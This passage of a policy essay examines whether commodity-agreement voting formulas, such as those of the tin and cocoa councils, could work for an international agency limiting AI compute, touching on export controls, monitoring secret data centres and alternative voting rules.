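China uses the same method further up the supply chain. It produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in radar and power chips, and a large share of the world's germanium, which is used in fibre optics and infrared lenses. Since August 2023, exporters of either metal have needed a Chinese government licence. In December 2024, China banned sales of both to the United States, a day after the United States tightened its export controls on chipmaking equipment and memory chips.

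In April 2025, China began to require licences for seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in small amounts for parts such as the strong magnets in chipmaking machines' motors. Under rules China announced that October, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to sell certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China would have reviewed applications connected with chips of 14 nanometres or below case by case.

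China suspended the October rules and the ban on metal sales to the United States in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, but kept the April licences. The truce is due to expire in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if Washington keeps the November rule on rented chips. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry calls that rule "long-arm jurisdiction". Under its October rules, however, China claimed similar authority over goods made abroad.

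A gallium shortage would probably have little effect on the production of AI processors at first, because they consist mainly of silicon. A shortage of rare earths could matter more over time, because the machines that make chips use them. Neither effect would appear in chip export data until factories had already cut output.

### How one member can change another's votes

Suppose an importers' chamber divides 1,000 votes purely by imports of AI chips. Country A imports 40 units, country C imports 30 and all other countries together import 30. A then uses its export controls to deny C 20 of its 30 units.

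| Importer | Units before | Votes before | Units after | Votes after | Votes after, with a cap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 400 | 40 | 500 | 400 |
| C | 30 | 300 | 10 | 125 | 150 |
| Others | 30 | 300 | 30 | 375 | 450 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

C loses 175 votes although it wants as many chips as before, and A gains 100 without buying any more. To block a decision that requires two thirds of the votes, C used to need help from members holding another 34 votes, and now it needs help from members holding another 209. A cap on votes keeps A from gaining any, but C still loses half of its own, and most of the surplus votes go to the other members.

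The example assumes that nobody else buys the 20 units, but during a shortage other customers would buy them. If A bought them all, it would have 600 votes before any cap and C would have 100. A three-year average would only spread the loss over time, leaving C with 250 votes after one year of denial, 192 after two and 125 after three.

The United States is the largest user of AI chips, and its foreign direct product rule lets it decide whether many other countries may buy them. Cocoa importers have no such control. Switzerland, for example, has no law that stops Ghana from selling cocoa to Russia.

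The United States has written such a ratio into a rule. In January 2026, the Federal Register (2026), the American government's official journal, published conditions for licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. One condition limited total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. If a treaty counted only that product and had only the United States and China as members, China could have at most a third of the votes. The rule did not guarantee shipments up to that limit, and by late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could ship to China under licence.

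When buyers expect an export control, the figures can move in the opposite direction. Chinese companies accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, when they were buying as many older machines as they could. The share has since fallen to about 20 per cent. If importers' votes had been based on equipment purchases, China would have gained votes while it was stockpiling and then lost them, although its factories still had the machines.

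US export controls can also reduce allies' production. Since the end of 2025, American suppliers have needed licences to send certain goods to Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, which previously had a standing exemption. BIS expected about 1,000 extra applications a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). Decisions in Washington therefore affect how many votes those factories bring, whichever country receives them.

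Drafters could correct for controls by basing votes on trade from before the controls began. But if sales of AI computing power keep growing at the current rate, the market after two years would be six times larger than the one used to set the votes. The treaty could instead credit C with the chips that other governments refused to sell it. C's companies would then have a reason to apply for far more chips than they wanted, since each refusal would earn C votes.

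Installed compute is the best of the four measures, but it is also especially easy for rivals to reduce. Counting compute by user would not help, because the November rule targets the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad.

The agency's council could in theory take over the controls and vote on them. Other members could then order the United States to license chips for China's armed forces, which no administration is likely to accept. If the controls stay outside the agency, the government that runs them still determines part of the voting formula.

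### When the figures are secret

To count compute, the agency needs to know which chips each member has. The United States already collects some of the best records. Companies that use the exemption for American data centres in Southeast Asia and Brazil must send BIS a monthly report listing the buyer, its ultimate parent company, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the number of chips. These reports contain nearly everything the agency would need to calculate votes, but American law generally keeps information from export licensing confidential.

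Military data centres are harder still, because a government may be unwilling to admit that one exists, let alone say how many chips it holds. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. The five states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and they keep their weapons sites out of it. Under an AI treaty with the same exemption, the agency would have to calculate votes without counting some of the largest members' most important chips.

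A supporter of the formula could answer that the agency can keep secrets, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) holds a great deal of confidential information about nuclear plants. However, the IAEA does not have to turn that information into a table of votes that every member can see.

In the eight-member example, each member had 5 votes plus 960 times its share of the world's chips, so anyone who knows a member's votes can calculate its share. If the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents, each vote beyond the first five represents about 18,000 of them. A member that declared a secret data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would gain between five and six votes, and its rivals would notice the increase.

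The agency could hide this by rounding votes to the nearest 50, so that each step covered about 900,000 H100-equivalents. A member near the edge of a step could then lose 50 votes through a small change, which would give members reason to contest every disputed data centre.

Keeping data centres secret would affect some members' votes more than others'. The United States is so far above the 400-vote cap that it could leave out many of its military data centres without losing votes. China would have to reveal its data centres or give up votes.

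### Whether governments accept being outvoted on security

*Balancing Design Objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) compares voting rules across many intergovernmental organisations. It associates security bodies with unanimity, which lets each government block a decision it cannot accept. The bodies closest to chip controls follow this pattern, although that does not prove that a new one must.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 governments coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, works by consensus. A new item goes on its control list only if no member objects, and each government then decides for itself whether to grant an export licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 members, also decides by consensus. Neither gives more votes to a country that exports more of the controlled goods.

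Under a consensus rule, one member can block a decision that most others support. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine it has been able to hold up additions to the control list that most members want. The United States and several allies have responded by adopting matching controls on some chip and quantum technology outside the arrangement. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also decides by consensus, China has been the leading opponent of India's application to join since 2016.

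Requiring every member to agree would remove the measurement problem, though. The Netherlands' 7 votes in the two-chamber example would count as much as Taiwan's 400, and nobody would need to argue about customs codes. But any member, including China, could block a decision to tighten a limit.

There is also good evidence that governments will sometimes accept a majority vote on security. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a surprise inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. No member has used that power, but nearly every government has agreed to it. Most countries have also accepted that the UN Security Council can outvote them, although its five permanent members kept a veto.

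The IAEA board's vote on Iran weakens any claim that an AI agency must decide everything by consensus. It gives much less support to the voting formula used in commodity agreements. Board members had one vote each, and Iran's uranium production did not affect the count. Iran had also already promised not to divert nuclear material, and the board was judging whether it had kept to the agreed inspections. Members of an AI agency might accept a vote on whether one of them has hidden a data centre, but they would probably be less willing to accept a vote on which chips that member's military may buy.

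### A partnership that coordinates without votes

Pax Silica is the main attempt so far to coordinate friendly governments on the AI supply chain. The United States launched it in December 2025 with a declaration that Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom also signed. The Netherlands took part in the launch but did not sign at the time. The partners want to cooperate on minerals, energy, chipmaking, data centres and other parts of the chain, and to rely less on suppliers they do not trust.

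The founding declaration sets out shared aims and leaves each government to carry them out under its own laws. It has no voting rule, so no one's share of chips has to be measured. A San Francisco Declaration followed on 15 November 2026.

The next day, BIS released its rule on rented chips. Singapore, one of the original signatories, was among the five countries that now needed licences. Chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chips for the United Arab Emirates, which joined Pax Silica in January 2026, also need a licence unless Washington has already approved every entity in the deal.

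Singapore and Israel could complain about US export controls, but they had no vote on them. A weighted vote would have helped them only if the United States had agreed to submit its controls to one, and it might never have joined a partnership that required this. Pax Silica suggests that close partners can work together on chips without agreeing on how to divide votes. But it has not had to get rivals to accept a common limit, as an AI agency would.

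### Commodities that governments treated as strategic

Commodities differ less from chips than the cocoa treaty suggests, because governments once treated some raw materials much as they now treat chips.

Natural rubber went into the tyres of military trucks and aircraft. In May 1951, during the Korean War, the UN General Assembly recommended an embargo on arms and strategic materials for China, and British-ruled Malaya stopped its rubber shipments there. Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), which was not yet a UN member, signed a five-year agreement in 1952 to send China rubber in exchange for rice, and lost American aid as a result. China could get round the embargo by changing suppliers because one country's rubber is much like another's, but it cannot get round export controls on EUV machines this way.

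Cuba's sugar is a similar case from the seller's side. The United States, then Cuba's largest customer, cut its purchases in 1960 and soon stopped them. The Soviet Union and China bought much of the sugar instead, so under a formula based on total exports, Cuba would have lost far fewer votes than the size of its lost market suggested.

Western governments decided what to keep from their rivals through a separate committee in Paris, known as CoCom, rather than through commodity councils. CoCom coordinated controls on trade with communist countries from 1950 to 1994 and needed unanimity to change its lists. The later rubber agreements came after the embargo on China had ended, and both the United States and China eventually joined them as importing members.

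Tin is evidence that security concerns do not always rule out weighted voting. The United States bought tin for a strategic stockpile in case a war cut off supplies from Southeast Asia. By the early 1960s it had about 350,000 tonnes, or roughly two years of world mine production. When it began to sell the surplus, producers feared that one government's decisions would undo their efforts to support the price. Yet the United States joined the fifth tin agreement in 1976 and sat in the consumers' chamber with the Soviet Union.

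The two rivals could both sit on the tin council partly because both wanted enough tin at a tolerable price. The United States also kept control of its stockpile. The council could object to American sales but could not vote to forbid them.

The United States joined the coffee agreement for security reasons. The Kennedy administration supported the 1962 treaty, three years after the Cuban revolution, because it feared that low coffee prices would make Latin American countries more open to communism. The United States held 400 of the importers' 1,000 votes and later used its customs service to enforce quotas that raised prices for its own consumers. It became less willing to enforce them as the Cold War ended. The quotas collapsed in 1989, and the United States left the organisation in 1993.

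A good's strategic value is not enough reason to reject trade-weighted votes. A government with a security interest may even accept burdens that it would refuse on commercial grounds alone. But the United States wanted Latin America to sell more coffee at a good price, whereas it wants China to have fewer advanced chips. Tin and rubber are more like chips, and governments kept control of stockpiles and embargoes for those goods instead of giving it to the commodity councils. A chip treaty could do the same with export controls, but its votes could not depend on chip trade or ownership. Otherwise, export-control officials would still be deciding how many votes other members get.

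## Testing the rule against the aim of limiting AI capability

Even if the treaty leaves out export controls, its voting rule has to suit what the members vote on. The old commodity councils voted on prices and export quotas, whereas an AI agency would vote on how capable an AI system anyone may build, so its members would have different reasons to keep, break or block an agreement.

### How a price band works

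A price band is a floor and a ceiling between which a commodity council tries to keep the market price. Under the *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)*, which took effect in 1982, the ceiling was 30 per cent above the floor and the band had three equal parts. With a floor of 100, the standing instructions to the manager of the council's buffer stock came to this:

| Market price | What the manager did |
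|---|---|
| 130 or more | Had to sell until the price fell or the tin ran out |
| 120 to 130 | Could trade, but had to sell more than he bought |
| 110 to 120 | Could trade only if two thirds of the votes in each chamber allowed it |
| 100 to 110 | Could trade, but had to buy more than he sold |
| 100 or less | Had to buy until the price rose or the money ran out |

The council could also limit exports if the stock filled up with tin. This required two thirds of the votes in each chamber when the stock was 70 per cent full, and more than half in each when it was 80 per cent full.

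Exporters wanted a higher price band and importers a lower one, but both could gain from a steadier price, which would help mining companies plan investment and can makers plan costs. Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, a legal history of the tin agreements, explains that importing countries accepted export limits because these were supposed to be temporary. They also expected the buffer stock to help producers when prices were low and consumers when they were high, so neither side would lose much over time.

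The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets* finds that prices became less volatile under the post-war tin and wheat agreements, more volatile under the sugar agreement and about the same under the others.

### Why the tin agreement collapsed

In 1981, during a recession, the world used only 85 per cent as much tin as it produced. The council raised the price band anyway, and in April 1982 it limited exports to defend the new floor. Members cut their exports by almost 40 per cent for three years.

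Producers outside the agreement took advantage of the high price. Brazil, which had never joined as a producer, increased its exports by more than half in 1984, to over a tenth of the world total. Smugglers in Southeast Asia sold about the same amount. The buffer stock had to keep buying, and in 1982 alone it bought 51,665 tonnes, more than a quarter of what the world normally used in a year.

The council paid for much of this with loans. It had also set its floor price in Malaysian ringgit, which followed the US dollar, while it borrowed mostly in sterling. As the dollar strengthened, the floor price rose from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985. Then the dollar fell, and the council's tin was worth less in sterling. In October 1985 the council ran out of money, owing banks and metal brokers £900 million. Its 22 members refused to pay, the price of tin crashed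 and mines closed around the world.

*The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concludes that such agreements need realistic prices and control over a high share of production. An AI agency would also need the second. If its members limited their own AI development while a large country outside kept building, they would be in the same position as Malaysia, which limited its tin production while Brazil, a non-member, expanded. The concentration of chipmaking would help, because an outsider without access to TSMC or ASML could not expand the way Brazil's mines did.

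However, the tin council's failure was at least visible and reversible. Anyone could read the price, and Mallory judges that the tin market suffered a severe but temporary setback. If an AI limit failed, governments could not count on noticing the failure or being able to reverse it.

### Why a member might exceed a capability limit

Tin exporters also had a reason to cheat, because a country that exported more than its quota got the high price that other countries' restraint had created. The difference between a price agreement and an AI agreement is therefore not simply that members want to comply with the first and not with the second.

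The difference lies more in what a cheat can gain and whether the others can take it back. A tin exporter that exceeded its limit by more than 5 per cent could have to contribute extra to the buffer stock, up to the size of the excess. If it kept exporting too much, the council could reduce its later quotas. These penalties roughly cancelled the gain. A forbidden AI model trained in secret would be much harder to take back. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that even if a country deleted every copy, other governments might be unable to verify that it had.

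Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the choice facing two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. Gan assigns each outcome a value that combines the chance of catastrophe, the cost of development and the benefit of strategic control. One country's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

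Without monitoring, a country does better by advancing, whether or not its rival does. If both advance, each gets 1.0 when it could have had 2.5.

Monitoring can remove the incentive to advance secretly. In the model, a country caught in time gets only 1.0, because its rival also resumes the race. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, secretly advancing is worth 3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p*. Complying is worth 2.5, which is more once *p* exceeds about 0.32, so inspectors do not need to catch every violation.

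Monitoring has to catch a secret programme while the rival can still respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would at first need 12 months to catch up. After two years of the pause it would need fewer than six, because both countries would have kept installing chips that a secret programme could use. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the two countries would have no reason to start it if monitoring cost twice as much.

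Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and has no evidence for the values countries place on survival or control, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism still matters for a voting rule, because a formula that gives countries more votes for installing chips would encourage the growth that shortens the time to respond.

### A cap on everyone or denial to one rival

Governments use the word "limit" for two different policies. One is a general cap, a restriction that every member accepts. The other is denial, in which some countries try to hold one rival back while they continue their own development, as the United States does with its export controls on China.

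A general cap is meant to make both countries pause, which gives each 2.5 under Gan's payoffs, so both might agree to it. Denial is meant to let one country advance, for 3.2, while the other waits, for 0.6. The second country would rather race for 1.0, so it would not agree to denial and would use any votes it had to stop it. Allies can coordinate denial among themselves, but a council that includes the target can hardly run it.

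A general rule can also work like denial, depending on how the members write it. Suppose three countries have 60, 30 and 10 units of compute. If the treaty freezes each at its present level, the first keeps twice as much as the second and six times as much as the third. If the treaty instead caps every country at 30 units, only the first has to give anything up. The first country will prefer the freeze, and if votes are allocated by compute, it will also have the most votes when the council chooses between the two.

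An agreement can combine the two policies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit its own training runs, control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and offer countries that join access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. An outsider could end its exclusion by accepting the same limits as the members, which China cannot do under the present American controls. The tin treaty had a mild version of this arrangement. While export limits were in force, the council could discuss with importing members how to favour tin from producers that had joined.

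### How votes based on capacity reward building

A hypothetical council divides 1,000 votes by installed compute, with no basic votes and no cap on any member's votes. One member has 40 of the world's 100 units of compute.

| | Member's compute | Total compute | Member's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 100 | 400 |
| Member adds 20 | 60 | 120 | 500 |
| Others also grow by half | 60 | 150 | 400 |

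The member gains 100 votes by expanding its compute by half. Once the other members do the same, each has its original number of votes again, but the world has 50 per cent more compute. A member that refused to expand would have lost votes.

Commodity rules could create similar incentives. When the tin council limited exports, it divided the permitted tonnage according to each producer's output or exports in the last four quarters without limits. A producer that expected limits therefore had a reason to mine as much as it could beforehand. Coffee agreements in the 1970s and 1980s allocated part of the export quota according to the stocks each exporter held. In the 1980s, while OPEC's members were discussing quotas tied partly to oil reserves, several announced very large increases in reserves without comparable discoveries.

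The tin agreement also made votes expensive to hold. Each vote cost a member one two-thousandth of the administrative budget, and contributions to the buffer stock rose with a country's share of production or consumption. A producer with 40 per cent of members' output owed the value of 6,000 tonnes of tin towards the planned normal stock. An AI agency could also charge members by the vote, but its fees would have to be enormous to matter compared with the price of the chips.

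The price of a vote is also the best objection to the argument. If the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents and each costs $30,000, including its share of the data centre, 1 vote in 1,000 corresponds to about $500 million of equipment. Companies already spend such sums because they expect to earn them back, so votes would probably add little to the general pace of building.

Extra votes could matter more near a threshold. A member with 320 votes needs 334 to block a two-thirds decision alone. If no other member built anything, it could gain the 14 votes by adding about 360,000 H100-equivalents, for roughly $11 billion. The largest American cloud companies each spend more than that on data centres in a year. A government that expected an important vote might well think a veto worth the money, especially as it would keep the chips.

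Barnett warns that states could stockpile compute if they expect a ban, so that they have unmonitored capacity once it begins. Awarding votes for chips would give them a second reason to stockpile, unless the treaty based the count on a year before the talks began. Members would also be slow to switch off old chips, even those that cost more to run than they earned, because they would want to keep the votes.

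### Who could block a tighter cap

The members that own the most chips lose the most when a cap gets tighter, and a compute formula also gives them the most votes. In the eight-member example based on compute, the United States has 400 votes, China about 207 and the other six about 66 each, so the United States could block a tighter cap alone.

Côte d'Ivoire can also block decisions on cocoa, but when it does, the beans and their price are much the same the next day. A cap on AI training weakens while members argue, because developers learn to do more with the same compute. Blocking a tighter cap therefore has nearly the same effect as voting to loosen the existing one.

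Scher and colleagues defend a leading role for the biggest powers. They would start with an Executive Council made up of the United States and China, because no AI agreement can work without both. They expect to add other countries with significant power or leverage over AI, but would keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. On this view, a large holder's veto only formalises power it would have anyway, since a tighter cap that the United States opposed would be hard to enforce in American data centres, however many votes it had won.

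This is a good argument for giving some countries a veto, but a poor one for basing votes on compute. China's consent is as necessary as America's in this plan, yet the formula gives China about half as many votes. The United States and any five of the six smaller members would together have about 728 votes, enough to tighten the cap over China's objection. If the weighting exists because certain countries must agree, the treaty can instead name those countries and require their consent.

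The members could also agree at the start that the cap falls by a set amount each year, without a new vote, unless two thirds of the votes suspend the reduction. The United States could then no longer stop a tighter cap by itself, because it would need another 267 votes. It might refuse to join on those terms, but a government may find it easier to accept a schedule that also binds its rivals than to vote for each cut separately.

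Commodity treaties had automatic rules of this kind. When the council had limited tin exports and the price then stayed above the lowest third of the band for 12 market days in a row, the permitted tonnage normally went up without a vote. The rule could be automatic because tin had a market price every day, which the council did not have to estimate.

### Why success is harder to observe than a price

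The tin council missed its target band in 79 of the 276 months in its first 23 years, so it met the target about 70 per cent of the time. People have argued about whether the council deserved credit for meeting the target, but not about which months it did so.

An AI agency could count chips and training runs, but its aim would be to limit what the resulting systems can do. Developers need less compute every year to reach the same capability, because they find better training methods and data. According to Barnett, the agency would therefore have to keep lowering its compute threshold, and dangerous training would eventually become possible on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

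Nobody knows how fast this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an improvement of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, or about 6 times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance of it being between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at how little compute later models need to match earlier ones. MIRI, where Barnett, Scher and colleagues also work, favours a halt to advanced AI development.

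The estimates are uncertain because developers rarely publish how much compute they used and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds yearly reductions of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable. Ho reports a criticism of his own earlier work that the true rate could be up to 9 times slower.

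A cap might last far longer than the headline estimates suggest, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports experiments that account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only a factor of about 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year, did not depend on scale. If a cap stopped training runs from growing, many of the other gains might stop as well. Ho is cautious about experiments of this type because they use very small models to draw conclusions about runs up to 100,000 times larger. They also leave out better training data, which he thinks accounts for much of the recent progress.

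The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², while smaller runs would need no approval. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 1,000 of them take about a month to reach 10²⁴. The table shows how many chips could achieve the same result in a month if the run started a year later, and how long it would take before the run was small enough to need no approval.

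| Yearly improvement | H100s needed after one year | Time until the run escapes monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times (the part that does not depend on scale) | about 915 | about 51 years |
| 2.7 times (an estimate from 231 language models, 2012–2023) | 370 | about 4.6 years |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 100 | 2 years |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 17 | just over 1 year |

A council that relied on the first row could leave its threshold alone for decades, while one that relied on the last row would have to act almost at once. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. The agency would then have to find out what researchers are thinking about, and it would have no measure of that comparable to the price of tin. They suggest interviews and whistleblowers, which can help but would not give the council a number to vote on.

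Without a cap, developers improve their models partly by using more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If software improves tenfold a year, a cap would stop the smaller of the two sources of progress. The two are hard to separate, though, for the same reason that the 9 per cent figure is so low.

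This also makes compute a less reliable basis for votes. A country with 10 units of compute can train about as capable a model as a country with 40 if its software is 4 times as efficient, but the formula would still give the second country 4 times as many votes. To count software as well, the agency would have to estimate how efficient each member's secret methods are, which is hardly practical.

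### The 1986 chip agreement

Chips can fit a price agreement, and governments have already made one. In September 1986, the United States and Japan settled a dispute over memory chips, which American companies accused Japanese companies of selling below cost. The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company from that company's costs. Japan also agreed to monitor prices on exports to other countries. In a side letter, it acknowledged the American expectation that foreign companies would have more than 20 per cent of Japan's chip market within five years, about double their share at the time.

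The agreement had some of the strengths of a commodity agreement. Memory chips of a given type were nearly interchangeable, as tin is, and both governments could look up prices and market shares. When the US government decided in April 1987 that Japan was not complying, it imposed 100 per cent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. The penalty was crude, but it could be scaled to the dispute and later withdrawn.

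The agreement also had familiar weaknesses. Memory prices rose sharply in 1988, partly because of the price floors and partly because demand had recovered. American computer makers paid more, and Japanese memory makers earned large profits. South Korean companies, above all Samsung, used the high prices to expand, much as Brazil had done in tin. The European Community, which bought chips but had no part in the agreement, complained under world trade rules, and in 1988 a panel ruled against Japan's controls on export prices.

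When the two governments renewed the agreement in 1991, they dropped the price floors and put the 20 per cent market-share target in the main text. Foreign companies' share passed 20 per cent at the end of 1992. The target may have lasted longer than the price floors because meeting it did not depend on producers in other countries.

The case makes chips look less different from commodities. Two governments could bargain over chip prices and market share even though they considered the industry strategic. Neither was trying to limit what anyone could do with a chip. They didn't need a voting formula because each had to agree. The European complaint suggests that a council with an importers' chamber might have given other buyers a way to object before the prices took effect.

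### The 2026 memory shortage

The memory shortage is a more recent test, and this time governments did not plan the limit on supply. Memory makers moved production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area for the same amount of storage. Phone and computer makers had to pay much more for the remaining ordinary memory. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under Crucial, its consumer brand.

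Memory chips divide sellers and buyers much as cocoa does. South Korean and American memory makers profit from high prices, while the companies that buy memory want more supply. Governments on both sides could gain from steadier investment. A council for memory chips, with exporters and importers in separate chambers, would make more sense than one for AI capability.

A buffer stock would still be a bad idea. Tin bought in 1956 was as good as new in 1985, but customers for the latest AI chips would not want high-bandwidth memory from a few generations earlier. A stock of memory would lose value every year even if the general price of memory stayed inside its target band.

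The shortage also shows that a limit can be profitable for producers, as coffee quotas were. Suppose chipmakers sell 10 million AI chips a year at $30,000 each, and each chip costs $10,000 to make. Their profit is $200 billion. If a general cap reduces sales to 8 million and the price rises to $40,000, their profit rises to $240 billion. Taiwan and South Korea might then support the cap for commercial reasons, and companies that already owned chips could charge more to rent them out. Members would then share a gain from the limit, which weakens the contrast with commodity agreements.

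Chipmakers' interests depend on what the agency limits. A cap on chip output makes chips scarce, but a cap on the size of training runs could reduce demand for chips and lower their price, unless companies used the chips to run existing models instead. Chipmakers might therefore vote for a cap on output and against a cap on training runs, although the cap on training runs is closer to the agency's purpose.

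If China stayed outside the agreement, high prices would also encourage smugglers and give China's chipmakers more reason to expand. The tin council lost control of its market in much the same way. High prices would not show that the limit was working, either. Memory was scarce and expensive in 2026, yet sales of AI computing power kept growing fast.

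## Comparing the voting rules that could replace the commodity formula

The cocoa formula depends on a uniform good that officials can measure, two camps of members, suppliers who can replace one another and a shared interest in steady trade. Drafters who cannot rely on these conditions could keep the formula but freeze its figures. They could instead borrow a rule based on separate majorities, reserved seats, financial contributions, equal votes or consensus among suppliers. No voting rule can give members a shared interest in steady trade, so drafters can at most choose one that doesn't reward members for building more chips.

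### Freezing the figures

The smallest change is to calculate the votes from one year's figures and not update them. Environmental treaties already set limits this way. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, based most countries' cuts on their output and use in 1986, so a country that expanded production after that year did not normally get a larger allowance.

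Freezing the votes would remove the reward for building, because a member would gain no votes by installing chips, and the United States could not reduce China's votes by refusing licences. It would also ease the measurement problem, since members would have to agree only once on a unit and on who owns which chips. The other two conditions would not change. ASML would still count for almost nothing, and two chambers would still divide the members badly.

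The figures would also become outdated quickly because sales of AI computing power are growing so fast. A country with no AI chips in the baseline year would still have only its five basic votes, however large its industry became.

Members could agree to revise the figures, but those who benefit from the old ones would resist. At the International Monetary Fund, where votes follow quotas based mainly on the size of each economy, changing the quotas takes 85 per cent of the votes. According to Forethought, the United States is the only country that can block a change alone. Forethought also thinks that the United States has too many votes and that China and Europe have too few.

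### A majority for each part of the industry

The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, divides voting countries into more than two groups. As Forethought describes it, the authority's council has separate chambers for large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, countries that export the same minerals from land, and developing countries. Important decisions need two thirds of the whole council and at least a tie in every chamber.

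A chip version could have groups for designers, fabricators, equipment makers, compute holders and other states. Drafters would need only a ranking to fill the groups, because whether a country is among the largest fabricators does not depend on its exact market share. The rule would also fix the problems with the conditions about camps and replaceable suppliers, since countries at a chokepoint would have their own group.

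The difficulty is that some countries belong in several groups. The United States designs chips, makes equipment and holds most of the compute. If each of the eight members in the earlier example may sit in only one group, a plausible arrangement is:

- designers: the United States
- fabricators: Taiwan and South Korea
- equipment makers: the European Union and Japan
- compute holders: China
- other states: Malaysia and Singapore

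The United States and China each have a veto because each is alone in a group. If both sat in the designers' group and the compute holders' group, a disagreement between them would be a tie, and under the seabed rule neither could block a decision alone. The clause on ties would matter more than the names of the groups, because a rule that required a majority in favour would give both countries their vetoes back.

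The Montreal Protocol, which limits dangerous chemicals, is a closer precedent for an AI agency because its members vote on tightening limits, and the result binds even those who voted against. At first, a stricter limit needed support from two thirds of the countries voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled chemicals. This consumption test was much like trade share, but governments gave it up within a few years, when they wanted large developing countries to join. In 1990, they agreed to replace it with separate majorities among developing countries and among all the others.

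### Seats for the most advanced countries

The IAEA gives technically advanced countries seats on its board but no extra votes. Under its Statute, the outgoing board names the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, "including the production of source materials" such as uranium. If a region has none of the ten, the board adds that region's most advanced member. The full membership elects 22 more countries for two-year terms. Each of the 35 board members has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions, although the budget requires a two-thirds majority.

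The negotiators began with something closer to a commodity rule. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the board, describes a 1955 draft that reserved 5 of 16 seats for the main producers and contributors of nuclear material. Belgium, which then controlled the Congo's uranium mines, argued that producers had a right to seats because the agency could not exist without them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could make a similar argument about chips.

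Other governments objected. Burma feared a monopoly, and Egypt wanted countries that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a colonial situation in the atomic age. The negotiators kept only two seats for producers of source material, and these seats rotated among Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. The present Statute has no such seats, and producing uranium is now only one part of being "most advanced".

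The board judges which members are most advanced, so nobody has to calculate shares or sort members into camps. A country at a chokepoint gets a voice but cannot block a decision alone. However, the judgement can be political. In 1977, because of opposition to apartheid, the board gave Africa's place to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a much larger nuclear industry.

Seats are also slow to change. Mayhew reports that governments agreed in 1984 to add a designated seat, which went to China, but the amendment took effect only in 1990. Another amendment from 1999 is still not in force, because two thirds of the members must ratify it. A country's position in AI can change a lot in that time.

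### Votes for money

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, gave votes to its investors. Under its permanent agreement (as published by JAXA, Japan's space agency), a governor's vote equalled the part of its investment share that came from using the satellites for services such as international calls. Intelsat billed members for that use, so it already had the figures.

The negotiators knew that this would concentrate power. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) records Kuwait's objection that fewer than ten countries would hold more than two thirds of the shares. Under the final rules, an important decision could pass without the largest investors' agreement, because it needed either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors, whatever their shares.

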